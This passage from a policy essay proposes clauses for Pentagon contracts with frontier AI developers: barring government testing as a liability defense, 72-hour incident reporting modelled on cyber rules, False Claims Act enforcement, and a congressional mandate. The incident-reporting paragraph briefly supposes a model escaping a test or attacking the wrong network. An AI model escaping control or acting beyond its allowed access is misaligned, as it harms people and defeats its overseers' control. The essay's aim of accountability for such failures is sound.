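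Another clause could stop a developer from using government testing or approval as a defense. Federal contracts with architects and engineers already have a similar clause, under which the government's approval of their work does not waive its rights or excuse their negligence. That clause protects only the government, so an AI version would have to cover third parties too. The developer could still use a test result to show what it knew, but couldn't argue that passing the test ended its responsibility.

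Incident reporting rules for defense contractors could also be extended to AI. Contractors must generally report, within 72 hours, cyberattacks on systems that hold sensitive military information. An AI clause could require the same when a model escapes a test, attacks the wrong network or contributes to an injury. The first report could be classified, but an unclassified account of the type of failure, the harm and the repair would be due within a year. Without the unclassified account, the people harmed might not learn what the Pentagon knows about the accident.

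These promises matter only if someone enforces them. In 2025 Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought part of Raytheon's business, agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations that Raytheon had not met cybersecurity requirements in defense contracts. A former Raytheon engineering director had sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf, and received about $1.5 million of the settlement. The Act gives employees a strong reason to report a broken promise, but it compensates the government, not people injured by the product.

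Neither side has much reason to add these clauses voluntarily, because the developer wants less liability and the Pentagon wants low prices and quick delivery. Congress could require the clauses in any agreement for a frontier model, including "other transaction" agreements, and require the Pentagon to publish them. An enemy would learn almost nothing about a model's abilities from a clause on who pays for an accident.
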